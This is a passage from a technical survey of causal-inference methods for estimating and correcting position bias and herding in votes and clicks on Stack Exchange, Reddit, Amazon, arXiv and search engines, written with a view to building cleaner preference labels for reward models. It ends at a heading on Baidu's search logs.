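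Ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, depending on the site. On Math, the coefficient was 0.179 with all the instruments and controls, and 0.113 with ordinary regression. Both badges and votes are on a logarithmic scale. If an answer would have scored 4 when its author had no gold badge, a first gold badge would raise the score to about 4.7 using the instrumental-variable estimate, or about 4.4 using the ordinary regression estimate.

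Past popularity is probably related to ability. Some people are good at spotting questions that many others will want answered, and a good answer can draw readers to a question. The measures are also totals over all the questions a person has answered, so someone with 500 past answers will have a far higher total than someone with 5, even if the questions were equally popular. The totals therefore reflect how active a person has been, and the team had already rejected measures of activity. Averages per question would have avoided this problem.

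Five instruments for one cause allow a partial check. If all five were valid and badges had the same effect for everyone, each instrument used alone should give about the same estimate. On Math, without controls, the single-instrument estimates for gold badges ran from 0.153 to 0.234, each with a margin of error of about 0.002. Using all five together gave 0.133, lower than any single-instrument estimate, which is possible because two-stage least squares can give some instruments negative weight. Either some of the instruments affect votes other than through badges, or the effect of a badge varies between people. Agreement would have been only weak evidence that the instruments were valid, since all five could share the same flaw.

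Dev and colleagues also concluded that gold badges have two to three times the effect of silver and bronze ones, and suggested that voters find badges more prestigious than points. But they put each kind of badge in a separate model. With a single instrument and no controls, the estimate is the rise in votes that goes with the instrument, divided by the rise in badges, and the rise in votes is the same whichever badge is in the model. With views of past questions on Math as the instrument, the estimates were 0.234 for gold and 0.104 for silver. They differ only because silver counts rise more steeply with past views than gold counts do, so the difference isn't evidence about which badge impresses voters more. Combining the five instruments makes the arithmetic less simple, but the gold-badge estimate still includes any effect of silver badges and points.

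Another problem with the comparison with points is that points run into the thousands, while gold badges are rare. On Math, the coefficient for points was only 0.055 with all the instruments and controls, but going from 100 points to 10,000 would still raise one plus the score by about 29%. Going from no gold badge to one would raise it by about 13%.

### Early votes and position

Early votes determine an answer's position on Stack Exchange, so Dev and colleagues estimated the effects of early votes and position in one model. They split each question's history at the end of a "bias formation period", the time its answers take to receive a set percentage of all their votes. They tried percentages from 5 to 30. If a question's answers received 30 votes in all, a 30% period would end with the ninth vote. The causes are an answer's score and position at the end of the period, and the outcome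 is its score from later votes.

Two causes require at least two instruments. The team rejected early activity on the question, such as comments, because a popular question attracts votes both early and late. They rejected the date, weekday and hour of posting because these may affect later votes directly. They kept the delay between question and answer, and the answer's order of arrival. They argue that the second answer to a question has less time to collect early votes than the first, but that being second makes no difference afterwards.

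The table gives the coefficients when the period ends at 5% of the votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, as one would expect, because it mixes that effect with the effect of answer quality. It understated the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on English and 1.4 on Super User, but hardly at all on Math.

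The position coefficients are hard to interpret. Dev and colleagues number the top position 1, so a positive coefficient should mean that answers lower on the page gained more later votes. All the coefficients are positive, but they interpret them as an advantage for answers higher up and don't explain the sign. They may have reversed the scale.

If they didn't, differences in how popular the questions are could explain the result. Only a question with at least six answers has a sixth answer, and questions that attract many answers probably attract many voters as well. The order in which answers arrive would then share a cause with later votes, which was the team's reason for rejecting early activity on the question. This model controls for the site and the answerer's past points, but not for the question's popularity. Comparing answers only within the same question would have removed this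 problem.

Answer speed is a questionable instrument even within one question. A quick answer may be a few lines written from memory, while someone who replies the next day can read the earlier answers and correct them. Experts may also answer faster than beginners. Dev and colleagues control for the points a person has earned from answers, but concede that these are not a proxy for expertise. Their model also treats an answer's score and position as fixed once the period ends, although both keep changing as people vote.

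With two instruments and two causes, the data can't reveal whether exclusion has failed. Suppose that answering an hour sooner brings one extra early vote and moves an answer up half a place on average, and that arriving one place earlier in the queue brings one extra early vote and moves it up a whole place. Later votes rise by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second. Writing v for the effect of an early vote and p for the effect of a place on the page,

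$$v + 0.5p = 2, \qquad v + p = 3$$

so v is 1 and p is 2. Now suppose that one of the 3 extra votes came from elsewhere, perhaps because people who arrive first tend to write better answers. The second equation becomes v + p = 2, which makes v equal to 2 and p equal to 0. Position bias has vanished, and the equations fit just as well as before. A third valid instrument would add a third equation, which the first two answers might contradict.

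Estimating two effects at once also requires an extra assumption. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023) cites a result by Bhuller and Sigstad that two-stage least squares needs "no cross effects" when the effects vary. Roughly, once the model has accounted for position, whatever shifts early votes must not also shift position. This is hard to believe on a page sorted by votes, because one vote can move an answer to the top of a close thread but leaves the order of a lopsided thread unchanged.

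*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using instruments to correct reward models that have learned to favour long replies, bullet points and a confident tone. Each instrument would have to change how good a reply is without changing its style, and such variables are probably rare.

### Bursts of traffic

Another source of outside variation is a jump in traffic for reasons unrelated to the item of interest. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses such jumps in nine months of Amazon browsing logs from 2.1 million people. It estimates how many clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" happen because of the recommendation. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

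The team looked for days on which a product's traffic was at least five times each of its usual level, the previous day's level and the previous week's average. They found 4,774 of these shocks, affecting 4,126 products. They then kept the roughly 90% in which direct visits to the recommended products, such as those from searches, stayed fairly steady. Steady direct traffic suggests that whatever sent people to the first product didn't also make them want the recommended ones.

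In an invented example, the gloves usually get 20 visits a day, 2 of which lead to a click on the hat. On the day of a shock they get 220 visits and 8 clicks, while direct visits to the hat don't change. The 200 extra visits produced 6 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate the usual 20 visits would produce 0.6 clicks, so the other 1.4 of the usual 2 clicks probably come from people who would have found the hat without help.

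In the real data the rate was also about 3%, and the recommendations caused at most a quarter of the clicks on them. If the same fraction applied to all of Amazon's recommendations, they would account for about 8% of page visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The similar results are encouraging, though the two sites may have little in common.

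The estimate applies to people who arrive in a burst. They were somewhat more likely than other visitors to have a strong interest in that category of product. The products were also more popular than average, and e-books were overrepresented. Requiring steadier traffic to the recommended product makes the assumption more believable, but it selects recommendations that few people want, which pushes the estimate down.

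A second design by the same team doesn't need a sudden shock. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, divide the outcome into a part that the cause can affect (clicks on the recommended hat) and a part that it can't (direct visits to the hat). Let X be visits to the gloves, D direct visits to the hat, and U the demand for hats, which nobody observes. In the simplest version,

$$X = \gamma U + \text{noise}, \qquad D = \delta U + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{Cov}(X, D) = \gamma\delta \, \text{Var}(U)$$

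If the covariance is zero even though demand varies and affects direct visits (δ is not zero), then γ must be zero. This means demand for hats is not driving visits to the gloves, so the click rate in that period measures the effect of the recommendation.

The team tested more than 114,000 combinations of a product, a recommendation and a 15-day period, and over 7,000 passed. The causal click rate in these was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from simply counting clicks. A looser test let in more than 20,000 combinations, about a fifth of which may have been invalid. The method assumes connectedness, meaning that anything driving both visits to a product and clicks on the item recommended there also affects direct visits to the recommended item. Data can't confirm this, but it is plausible for a shop where people can reach any product by searching.

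Both designs would be harder to use on votes. If a popular newsletter links to a Stack Exchange thread, dividing each answer's extra votes by the extra visits gives its votes per additional visitor. That removes the effect of the thread's usual traffic but leaves position bias, because the newcomers see the answers in the same order as the regulars. They may also have different tastes. A split-door design would need a second measure of an answer's appeal that position can't affect, such as visits through direct links to that answer. A platform could log these visits, but the variables that Dev and colleagues took from the public archive include views of each question, not of each answer.

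### From the size of a bias to a corrected label

Dev and colleagues suggest that platforms could correct scores after the fact, and describe their estimates as a major step towards this. It is easy to overlook how much remains to be done. The method estimates how strongly votes respond to early votes, position or badges across a site. A preference label compares two particular answers, so a developer still has to remove the effect from each answer's score. With b as the number of later votes that each early vote brings in, the simplest correction for herding is

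$$\text{corrected later votes} = \text{later votes} - b \times \text{early votes}$$

Suppose answer A had 10 early votes and 40 later ones, and answer B had 2 early votes and 34 later ones.

| Assumed value of b | A, corrected | B, corrected | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 34 | A |
| 0.5 | 35 | 33 | A |
| 1.0 | 30 | 32 | B |

In Dev and colleagues' results, ordinary regression roughly doubled the estimated effect of early votes, so it could easily give 1.0 where the true effect is 0.5. Correcting the scores by 1.0 would then reverse a label that was right to begin with.

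Even a perfect estimate of the average b can still give the wrong label, because the correction assumes that b is the same for both answers. Suppose A is a long proof that few readers can check, so they rely heavily on its score, and each early vote brings in 0.9 later votes. B is a short answer that anyone can judge, and each early vote brings in 0.5. The corrected totals are then 31 for A and 33 for B, so the label should favour B. Using an average of 0.5 for both would have favoured A.

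*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), which is about medicine, makes the general point that the three conditions for an instrument are not enough to give its estimate a causal meaning. Another assumption is needed. One option is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, which the paper calls unrealistic in general, since sicker patients may benefit more or less than others. A weaker option is monotonicity, which means that the instrument never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from others. On Stack Exchange, this would mean that no answer gets fewer early votes by arriving sooner.

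*Two-stage least squares with treatment-covariate interactions for treatment effect heterogeneity* (2025) explains that, under monotonicity, two-stage least squares gives the average effect among the cases that the instrument moves. In Dev and colleagues' study, these are answers whose early votes or position depend on when they arrive. An outstanding answer that rises to the top whenever it appears contributes little to that average, but a correction would still apply the average to it. The position coefficient on Super User is more than twice the one on Math, so the effects clearly differ between sites, and they very likely differ between answers on the same site too.

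*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) extends the correction to a quality estimate for each answer. It models how each vote depends on the answer's rank and existing votes, then estimates the votes the answer would have received under other circumstances. Instead of using an instrument, it assumes that the only thing affecting both how the site displays an answer and how people vote on it is a single known confounder, which the model includes. It learns separate parameters for each community, which allows for differences between Math and English but not between a long proof and a short answer.

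Developers who train language models on corrected scores, as in the DeconfoundLM method, rely on these assumptions too. They could reduce the risk by keeping only the labels that stay the same across a range of plausible effects. In the example, A stays ahead if both answers have the same b and it is below 0.75. If their values of b differ and neither is negative, A stays ahead as long as its own b is below 0.6. A developer who is confident that b is below 0.6 for every answer on the site can therefore keep the label without knowing either value, but one who thinks A's b could be 0.9 would have to discard the pair.

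## Ranking changes, page cutoffs and arbitrary orderings

Answering speed is a doubtful instrument because people choose when to answer, and that choice may be related to the quality of their answers. This problem would go away if the platform moved items up and down the page for reasons unrelated to their content. Platforms sometimes do this unintentionally when they list new items in an arbitrary order, put two nearly tied items in different places, or change the sorting rule.

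### Lists in an arbitrary order

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economics papers, emails a list of the week's papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 it listed them by number, which each paper received when staff finished routine checks on it. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, argue that authors could hardly have manipulated this order. The employee who compiled the list told the researchers that no author had ever asked her about it.

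The team compared papers within the same email. They report that papers in first place got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. These figures are differences in natural logarithms, which understate percentage gains of this size. The actual percentage gains are roughly 39%, 34% and 31%.

If the order was arbitrary, the papers in first place should otherwise resemble the rest. They were similar in number of authors, the authors' previous output, and whether an author had written a highly cited paper. They differed in the day they were submitted and how long their checks took, because delayed papers went near the front of the next batch. Feenberg and colleagues adjusted for both differences and found that neither was related to citations. This evidence is about as convincing as it could be without a lottery.

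Each place further down the list reduced a paper's views by about 1%, but the last paper got about 18% more views and 25% more downloads than that trend would predict. Readers who skim may look at the top and the bottom and skip the middle. A developer who assumed that exposure always falls with rank would therefore overestimate how much readers prefer the last item.

When the order is arbitrary, position still affects download counts, but it causes a different kind of error in the labels. Suppose a developer took pairs of papers from the same email and labelled the one with more downloads as preferred. The paper listed first would win too often, but its position would be unrelated to its wording, so a reward model would have no phrase or style to associate with the undeserved wins.

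arXiv, where physicists post papers before journals publish them, had a rule that authors could exploit. Papers that arrived by 16:00 US Eastern time went into that evening's announcement, roughly in order of arrival, and later ones went into the next announcement. Anyone who submitted just after 16:00 therefore had a good chance of coming first the next day. In astrophysics, the ten minutes after the deadline brought in five times as many papers as any ten-minute period outside the half hour after 16:00.

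Haque and Ginsparg (2009) used submission times to separate authors who raced for the top from those who got there by accident. Their astrophysics data covered 23,165 papers from 2002 to 2004. They assumed that anyone who submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline was racing, and that anyone who submitted more than half an hour after it didn't care about position. They left out papers submitted in between. The racers' papers had a median of 20 citations several years later, compared with 9 for the others.

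The table shows how much higher the median was for papers in first place than for papers further down.

| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, accidental only | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, accidental only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| Particle physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

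Racing explains about half of the citation advantage in astrophysics and about a quarter in the two branches of particle physics. The rest seems to be an effect of visibility, even though the position lasted only one day.

The figures for papers that came first by accident may still be too high. For particle physics, Haque and Ginsparg counted everyone who submitted after the first 20 minutes as indifferent to position, including any author who aimed for the top but submitted at 16:25. A late arrival could come first only if few people had raced to submit that day or arXiv had removed an earlier paper. On a quiet day, each paper may get more attention wherever it appears in the list.

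The racers' announcements also had longer abstracts, with a median of 1,177 characters compared with 1,014 for the others, and more of them gave the authors' institutions (63% compared with 43%). A reward model trained on these citation counts would probably learn to favour long abstracts, partly because good papers tended to have them and partly because papers at the top of the list did.

### Items on either side of a cutoff

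At first sight, arXiv's 16:00 submission deadline is an ideal natural experiment. A paper that arrives at 15:59 goes to the bottom of that day's list and one that arrives at 16:01 goes to the top of the next day's, although a two-minute difference in arrival should be unrelated to a paper's quality.

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of such a cutoff. Let s be the variable that decides the treatment, measured so that the cutoff is at zero, and let Y be the outcome. The effect is the size of the jump in Y at the cutoff:

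$$\text{effect} = \lim_{s \downarrow 0} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow 0} E[Y \mid s]$$

Comparing outcomes on either side of a cutoff works if everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly there, which is plausible when people can't control exactly which side they land on. arXiv's authors could control it, and the surge of submissions after 16:00 shows that many did. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers near the end of the list also got a boost in two large branches of theoretical particle physics. In one branch, last-place papers submitted shortly before the deadline had even more citations than those that came last by accident. Comparing papers submitted at 15:59 with those submitted at 16:01 would therefore compare two unusual groups of authors, both with prominent places on the list.

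Companies that bid for search advertisements have less control over where their ads appear. Google orders ads by a score called AdRank, which combines the advertiser's bid with Google's rating of the ad. Kalyanam and Narayanan's (2013) patent application, *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, defines s as the difference between the AdRanks of two neighbouring ads. An ad that wins by 8.01 to 8.00 is almost the same as one that loses by 8.00 to 8.01, but it gets the higher place. Advertisers can't see their rivals' scores, so they can't aim to score just above them.

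Researchers can't usually see both scores either. Kalyanam and Narayanan obtained them because a large retailer had bought three of its competitors, and all four firms kept running their own advertising for a while. Google reported an ad's position as a daily average, which makes the comparison less precise if the ad moved during the day.

In their published study, *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) found much smaller effects than a simple comparison of positions would suggest, and only at some positions. Zimmerman (2015) gives the details in *Sridhar Narayanan*. The top ad below the search box and the top ad in the right-hand column each got about 20% more clicks than the ad beneath. Moving from third to second brought no gain. In the right-hand column, the third ad got 10.7% more clicks than the fourth, perhaps because it sat beside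 the first unpaid result. In the part of the column that users saw only after scrolling, moving from sixth to fifth brought 16.7% more clicks, and moving from seventh to sixth brought 19.5% more.

Attention on that page depended on the layout as well as the rank number, so a developer who fitted a smooth curve through the positions would misjudge the attention that several of them received. Position also mattered more for small advertisers than for large ones. If the same is true of forums, people will read a famous author's answer wherever it appears, and a standard correction for low position will give that author too much credit.

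On Stack Exchange, the point where two answers' scores are equal could serve as a cutoff. If one answer has 41 points and the other has 40, a single vote decides which is on top. The displayed scores are nearly equal but the positions differ, so a comparison near the cutoff would measure position bias with herding almost held fixed. Threads with few votes lose this advantage, because a score of 2 may look much better than a score of 1.

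A more serious difficulty is that voters can see both scores and may vote to change the order. *Was this review helpful to you?* (Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims, 2014) studied daily snapshots of Amazon reviews and found that a review got more votes when the site ranked it higher or lower than it deserved. The votes were more positive when it was ranked too low and more negative when it was ranked too high. If the researcher infers the deserved rank from the votes themselves, some of this pattern is automatic, because a review that happens to get favourable votes today will look as if it was ranked too low. The behaviour is still plausible. On Stack Exchange, one person's vote can correct the order when two answers are nearly tied, so voters may sort answers across the cutoff, much as arXiv authors did by timing their submissions.

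Reddit's "best" order has a safer cutoff because readers can't easily see how close two comments are on the lower bound that determines their rank. Reddit could run the comparison, but outsiders can't calculate the bound because Reddit no longer publishes separate totals of upvotes and downvotes.

Reddit's r/popular feed may have another cutoff. Chan and colleagues found that the rate of new comments fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped steeply. If readers have to load another batch of posts at about that point, the drop measures how much being on the next page reduces commenting. The drop could also have occurred because posts below rank 80 were already losing popularity. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the feed's ranking score, which Reddit keeps secret.

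Even a sound regression discontinuity design measures the effect only near the cutoff, which on Stack Exchange means between answers that are about equally popular. Position may matter more when one answer is far ahead, because readers who find what they want at the top have less reason to continue. The NBER emails provide weak evidence of this. When the first paper had a star author, the second got about 60% fewer downloads than the general trend down the list would predict, but only five emails met that condition, so the figure is very rough. Still, a developer who estimated position bias from near-ties could undercorrect the top answer's score in a thread where that answer is far ahead.

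### When a site changes its sorting rule

Until 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the asker's accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. It then began sorting accepted answers along with the others, so many accepted answers moved down the page although their text had not changed.

An answer's votes before and after the change are not enough to measure the effect, because votes also decline as a question ages. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change in a control group that kept its position:

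$$\text{effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{moved, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{moved, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{control, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control, before}})$$

The subtraction removes anything constant about each group, as fixed effects do. The remaining difference is the effect of the move if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the change, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

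Accepted answers on Stack Overflow that already had the highest score are a natural control group, since they were at the top under both the old and new ranking rules. In an invented example, the answers that moved went from 10 votes a month to 6, and those that stayed went from 20 to 16. Both groups lost 4 votes, so subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of zero. But the answers that moved kept 60% of their votes, while the others kept 80%. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so by this measure losing the top position reduced votes by a quarter.

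The same figures imply either no effect or a large one, depending on whether the researcher assumes parallel trends in votes in absolute or percentage terms. Percentage terms make more sense here because the votes an item can expect are proportional to its probability of being viewed. Long records from before the change would help researchers choose between the two assumptions.

The other answers in the same thread would make a poor control group because one of them moved up when the accepted answer moved down, so the comparison would count the same swap twice.

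Sites often change several things at once. If Stack Overflow had redesigned its voting buttons in the same week as the ranking change, the redesign would probably have affected both groups equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove its effect. A new warning on outdated accepted answers might not affect the groups equally, because accepted answers that already had fewer votes than another answer are more likely to be outdated.

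People also adapt to a new rule. Once accepted answers are no longer guaranteed the top position, readers may pay less attention to which answer was accepted, and experts may find it more worthwhile to answer old questions that already have an accepted answer. The first few weeks after the change are the least affected by these changes in behavior, but they contain the fewest votes.

An estimate of this kind would help correct existing datasets. The WorldPM team and Askell and colleagues both gave accepted answers extra credit. In the years when accepted answers were pinned to the top, that position also brought them votes, so both methods reward acceptance twice for answers from those years. The size of the correction depends on how many votes the position added.

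Two Reddit features could serve a similar purpose. Moderators can hide the scores of new comments for a set time, and they can put a thread into contest mode, which hides the scores and shuffles the comments.

If a subreddit hides each comment's score for the first 60 minutes, researchers could use a regression discontinuity design based on time. The comment's text, position and readership hardly change between the 59th minute and the 61st, so a jump in the voting rate would be evidence of herding. Researchers would need to analyze high-scoring and low-scoring comments separately, because revealing the scores might help one group and hurt the other, leaving the average unchanged.

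Contest mode comes close to the independent group in MusicLab. Votes don't affect a comment's position and nobody sees the totals, so among comments posted at about the same time, scores should mostly reflect approval rates. The main weakness is that moderators choose which threads use it. People who come to judge a competition may vote differently from people who are browsing, so comparing contest threads with ordinary ones would mix this difference with the effect of the display.

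None of SHP, ComPRed, LitBench and WorldPM uses any of these changes to select or correct its labels. For a developer who wants preference labels from Reddit, contest threads look like the most promising of these sources, though probably a small one.

Where no rule has changed, researchers can try to build a control group by matching. Chan and colleagues used matching to estimate that climbing at least one place on r/popular raised the rate of new comments by about 8%. But Reddit moved those posts because of how people were responding to them, so the estimate depends on how well the matching accounts for those responses. The team matched posts on several measures of commenting, but not on votes.

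That omission matters because, in the team's own regressions, posts that had recently received more votes had higher odds of climbing, and a doubling of those votes was associated with about 14% more new comments that were neither toxic nor removed. A post that was gaining votes would therefore tend to climb and attract comments even if its position made no difference, which could account for some of the 8%, and conceivably all of it. The team acknowledges that unobserved confounders prevent it from claiming "true causality".

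Matching changed one of the study's conclusions. In an earlier version that used only regressions, Chan and colleagues reported that posts near the top had a higher proportion of toxic or removed comments. The published version adds the matched comparison, in which climbing in the ranking raised the number of such comments by 8.7% and the number of all comments by 8.0%, with no significant effect on the proportion. The earlier result may have appeared because the posts that reach the top are ones that provoke more of these comments.

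### Two rankings of the same items

Search companies often test a new ranking program by randomly assigning users to it or to the old one. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) showed how to measure position bias from the records of such tests. They call the method intervention harvesting because the company has already made the interventions for another purpose.

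The method starts from the examination hypothesis, in which the chance of a click is p_k, the probability that the user looks at position k, times the document's relevance to that user. Researchers keep only the cases in which one ranker would put a document at position k and another would put it at position k′. Chance decides which ranker handles the search, so the average relevance r of these documents is the same in both positions. The expected click rates are then

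$$c_k = p_k \, r, \qquad c_{k'} = p_{k'} \, r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c_k}{c_{k'}} = \frac{p_k}{p_{k'}}$$

If a group of documents gets 300 clicks from 1,000 appearances at position 1 and 120 from 1,000 at position 3, users are 40% as likely to look at position 3 as at position 1. The researcher doesn't need to know how relevant the documents were, because the ratio is the same whether relevance is 30% and everyone looks at the top result or relevance is 60% and half of users do. When one ranker handles more searches than the other, the researcher weights the clicks to correct for the difference.

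The same search also doesn't have to occur twice, since an engineer can run the other ranker on a recorded query afterwards to find out where it would have put the document. A lucky early vote can't bias the ratio the way it biases a fixed-effects regression, because past popularity doesn't decide which of the two positions a given user sees.

Agarwal and colleagues checked harvesting against deliberate experiments on arXiv's search engine, where they ran three rankers for about eleven weeks in 2018. They randomly swapped the top result with a lower one in half of some 53,000 searches and used the other half for harvesting. The two methods produced similar curves of viewing probabilities, and harvesting had narrower margins of error. The setting was favourable to harvesting because all three rankers agreed on the position of only 7% of the documents.

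Google Drive was a harder test because its two rankers gave the same top five results in 75% of searches, and most of the differences in the rest were between nearby positions. The estimates still came close to those from a swap experiment, although Google had run that experiment at another time and with another ranker. Using each position's overall click rate as its viewing probability gave the worst results. Rankers put relevant documents near the top, so click rates there reflect relevance as well as visibility.

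Few documents move from position 1 to position 5, so the team's preferred estimator fits every pair of positions at once. In simulations, multiplying the ratios for neighbouring positions needed at least ten times as much data for the same accuracy. Errors grew sharply when hardly anyone looked at the lower positions, because those positions got too few clicks.

The basic method assumes that one set of viewing probabilities applies to every search. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) relaxes this assumption by making the same comparison within each context, which allows for people scrolling further in some kinds of search than in others.

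A forum could do the same with votes by showing two orders of a thread to randomly chosen visitors. Both groups would see the same answer with the same score at the same moment. If P(vote) = v × r × h, dividing one group's vote rate by the other's would cancel the answer's appeal (r) and the herding factor (h), leaving the ratio of its visibilities (v) in the two orders. Outsiders can't get this ratio by comparing Reddit users who sort by "best" with those who sort by "new", because those users chose their order and the method fails if different kinds of people see different orders.

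Cancelling r also assumes that an answer's position doesn't affect how readers judge it, which the Amazon results contradict. In the invented example below, 1,000 people see the top answer and 250 see the second. Readers are more likely to upvote an answer when it is ranked lower than it deserves, and less likely when it is ranked higher.

| Answer | Upvotes at the top | Upvotes in second place |
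|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 60 (6% of viewers) | 20 (8% of viewers) |
| Weaker answer | 30 (3% of viewers) | 10 (4% of viewers) |

Each answer gets three times as many votes at the top, so harvesting would estimate the ratio of visibilities as 3 when it is really 4. The corrected label is still right. If the site puts the weaker answer on top, the raw votes favour it by 30 to 20, but multiplying the second answer's votes by 3 gives the better answer a lead of 60 to 30. When the site ranks both answers correctly, readers approve of them at rates of 6% and 4%, a ratio of 1.5, but the corrected votes give a ratio of 2. Voters who try to fix the ranking push the totals towards the order they believe in, which distorts any estimate of the strength of the preference more than the direction of the label.

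## Weighting feedback by its chance of being given

A platform that has measured how visible each position is, through deliberate swaps or by harvesting old ranking tests, can use those measurements to correct its vote and click counts. Inverse propensity weighting divides each vote or click by the probability that a visitor saw the item. If only 20% of visitors see an answer, each upvote on it counts as five, because for every visitor who saw the answer and approved, about four others would have approved but never scrolled that far.

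Let e be the propensity, here the probability that a visitor sees the answer, and let r be the share of viewers who would upvote it. Let c be 1 if a given visitor upvotes the answer and 0 otherwise. The visitor has to see the answer and also approve of it, so c equals 1 with probability e × r. On average, the weighted vote is

$$E\left[\frac{c}{e}\right] = \frac{e \times r}{e} = r$$

and visibility cancels out. Suppose 1,000 people visit a thread. All of them see answer A and 50 upvote it, while 200 see answer B and 20 upvote it. A's votes count once each and B's count five times, so the weighted totals are 50 and 100, and the label favours B.

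Dividing each answer's vote total by its exposure would give the same result here, but weighting each vote also works when an answer changes position. A vote that arrives while B sits where 20% of visitors look counts five times, and one that arrives after B has reached the top counts once. A final score doesn't show where an answer stood when each vote came in, so only the platform, or someone who recorded the page repeatedly, can apply the method. Like any correction for exposure alone, weighting doesn't correct for herding.

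### Small and mistaken propensities

The estimates average out to the true value for any propensity above zero, but individual estimates vary widely when the propensity is small. The table assumes 1,000 visitors and an answer that 10% of viewers would upvote.

| Visitors who see the answer | Weight per vote | Expected votes | Standard error of the estimated approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 0.9 points |
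| 20% | 5 | 20 | 2.2 points |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 10 points |

In the last row, more than a third of such answers would get no votes and an estimated approval rate of zero. About a quarter would get two or more votes and an estimate of at least 20%.

The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. With a minimum of 10%, the single expected vote in the last row is weighted by 10 instead of 100. This makes the estimate stable, but it averages 1% when the true value is 10%, and the error always lowers the estimates for answers that few people see.

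Mistaken propensities cause a different problem. If 400 people saw B instead of the assumed 200, then 5% of its viewers upvoted it, the same as for A, but weighting its votes by five would still give it a lead of two to one.

### Training search engines on clicks

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used these weights to train search rankings on clicks. Their method adds up the positions that a ranking gives to the results users wanted, so a lower total is better. It divides each clicked result's position by the chance that the user saw the result where it originally appeared:

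$$\text{cost of a ranking} = \sum_{\text{clicked results}} \frac{\text{position in that ranking}}{\text{propensity when clicked}}$$

Suppose everybody sees the first result and 20% see the fifth, and the logs contain two clicks on the first and one on the fifth. Rankings are compared by adding up the positions of the clicked results, and a lower total is better. Without weights, the total is 2 × 1 + 5 = 7 for the existing order and 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 if the two results are swapped, so the swap looks like a mistake. But only one in five people see the fifth result, so its click should count five times. The totals are then 2 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 27 for the existing order and 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 for the swap, so the fifth result belongs on top.

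The sum includes only clicks, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether users saw the results they didn't click. The same search doesn't have to occur twice either. Versions of positivity and unconfoundedness still have to hold, meaning that every result a user would want needs some chance of being seen, and the propensity must depend only on things the site records.

To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues ran a small pilot experiment that moved results from random lower ranks to the top. FairPairs, another technique, swaps neighbouring results at random. Each result in a pair then appears in the upper place half the time, so a researcher can compare clicks on the two without estimating propensities. Both techniques sometimes show users a worse order than the site could have offered.

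An older approach assumes that someone who clicks the third result has read and rejected the first two. Joachims and colleagues describe the resulting preferences as accurate, but they can only favour a lower result over a higher one, and models trained on them tend to reverse the ranking. The timestamp rule behind the Stanford dataset is one-sided in the same way. Propensity weights avoid this because clicks on top results still count, but for less. In simulations, the weighted method was robust to noisy clicks and errors in the propensities. It also improved results on a working search engine.

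### When logs can separate visibility from appeal

Developers who don't want to swap results often estimate visibility and appeal together from ordinary logs. They look for a visibility value for each position and an appeal value for each item whose products match the observed click rates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifiability Matters* that this can recover the relative appeal of all the items if and only if the positions form a single connected network, where two positions are linked if at least one item has appeared in both.

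Suppose answers A and B have each appeared in first and second place, and answers C and D have each appeared in third and fourth. Doubling the estimated visibility of the two lower places and halving the estimated appeal of C and D leaves every predicted click rate unchanged. The logs are therefore enough to rank A against B and C against D, but not A against C. If the site also showed C in second place to enough visitors, the logs would be enough to rank all four answers.

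Some items are better than others for making this connection. If r is the share of viewers who click the item, and e₁ and e₂ are the visibilities of the two places, Chen and colleagues' result implies that the number of displays needed is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r e_1} + \frac{1}{r e_2} - 2$$

If everybody sees one place and half of visitors see another, the expression is 4 for an answer that half of its viewers click and 28 for one that a tenth click, so the popular answer needs a seventh as many displays. A developer who can't run any swaps can treat two places as equally visible, which supplies the missing comparison but introduces some error.

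The dots can also stand for combinations of circumstances, such as position, displayed score and page layout. Each added circumstance creates more combinations and makes repeat appearances rarer, so a connected network needs more data. If no combination ever recurs, a model can rate every answer as equally good and attribute all the differences in votes to circumstances. Forum data come close to this when a developer tries to account for position, score and age together. Chen and colleagues also found the problem in a public dataset of real web search sessions.

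### Baidu's search logs

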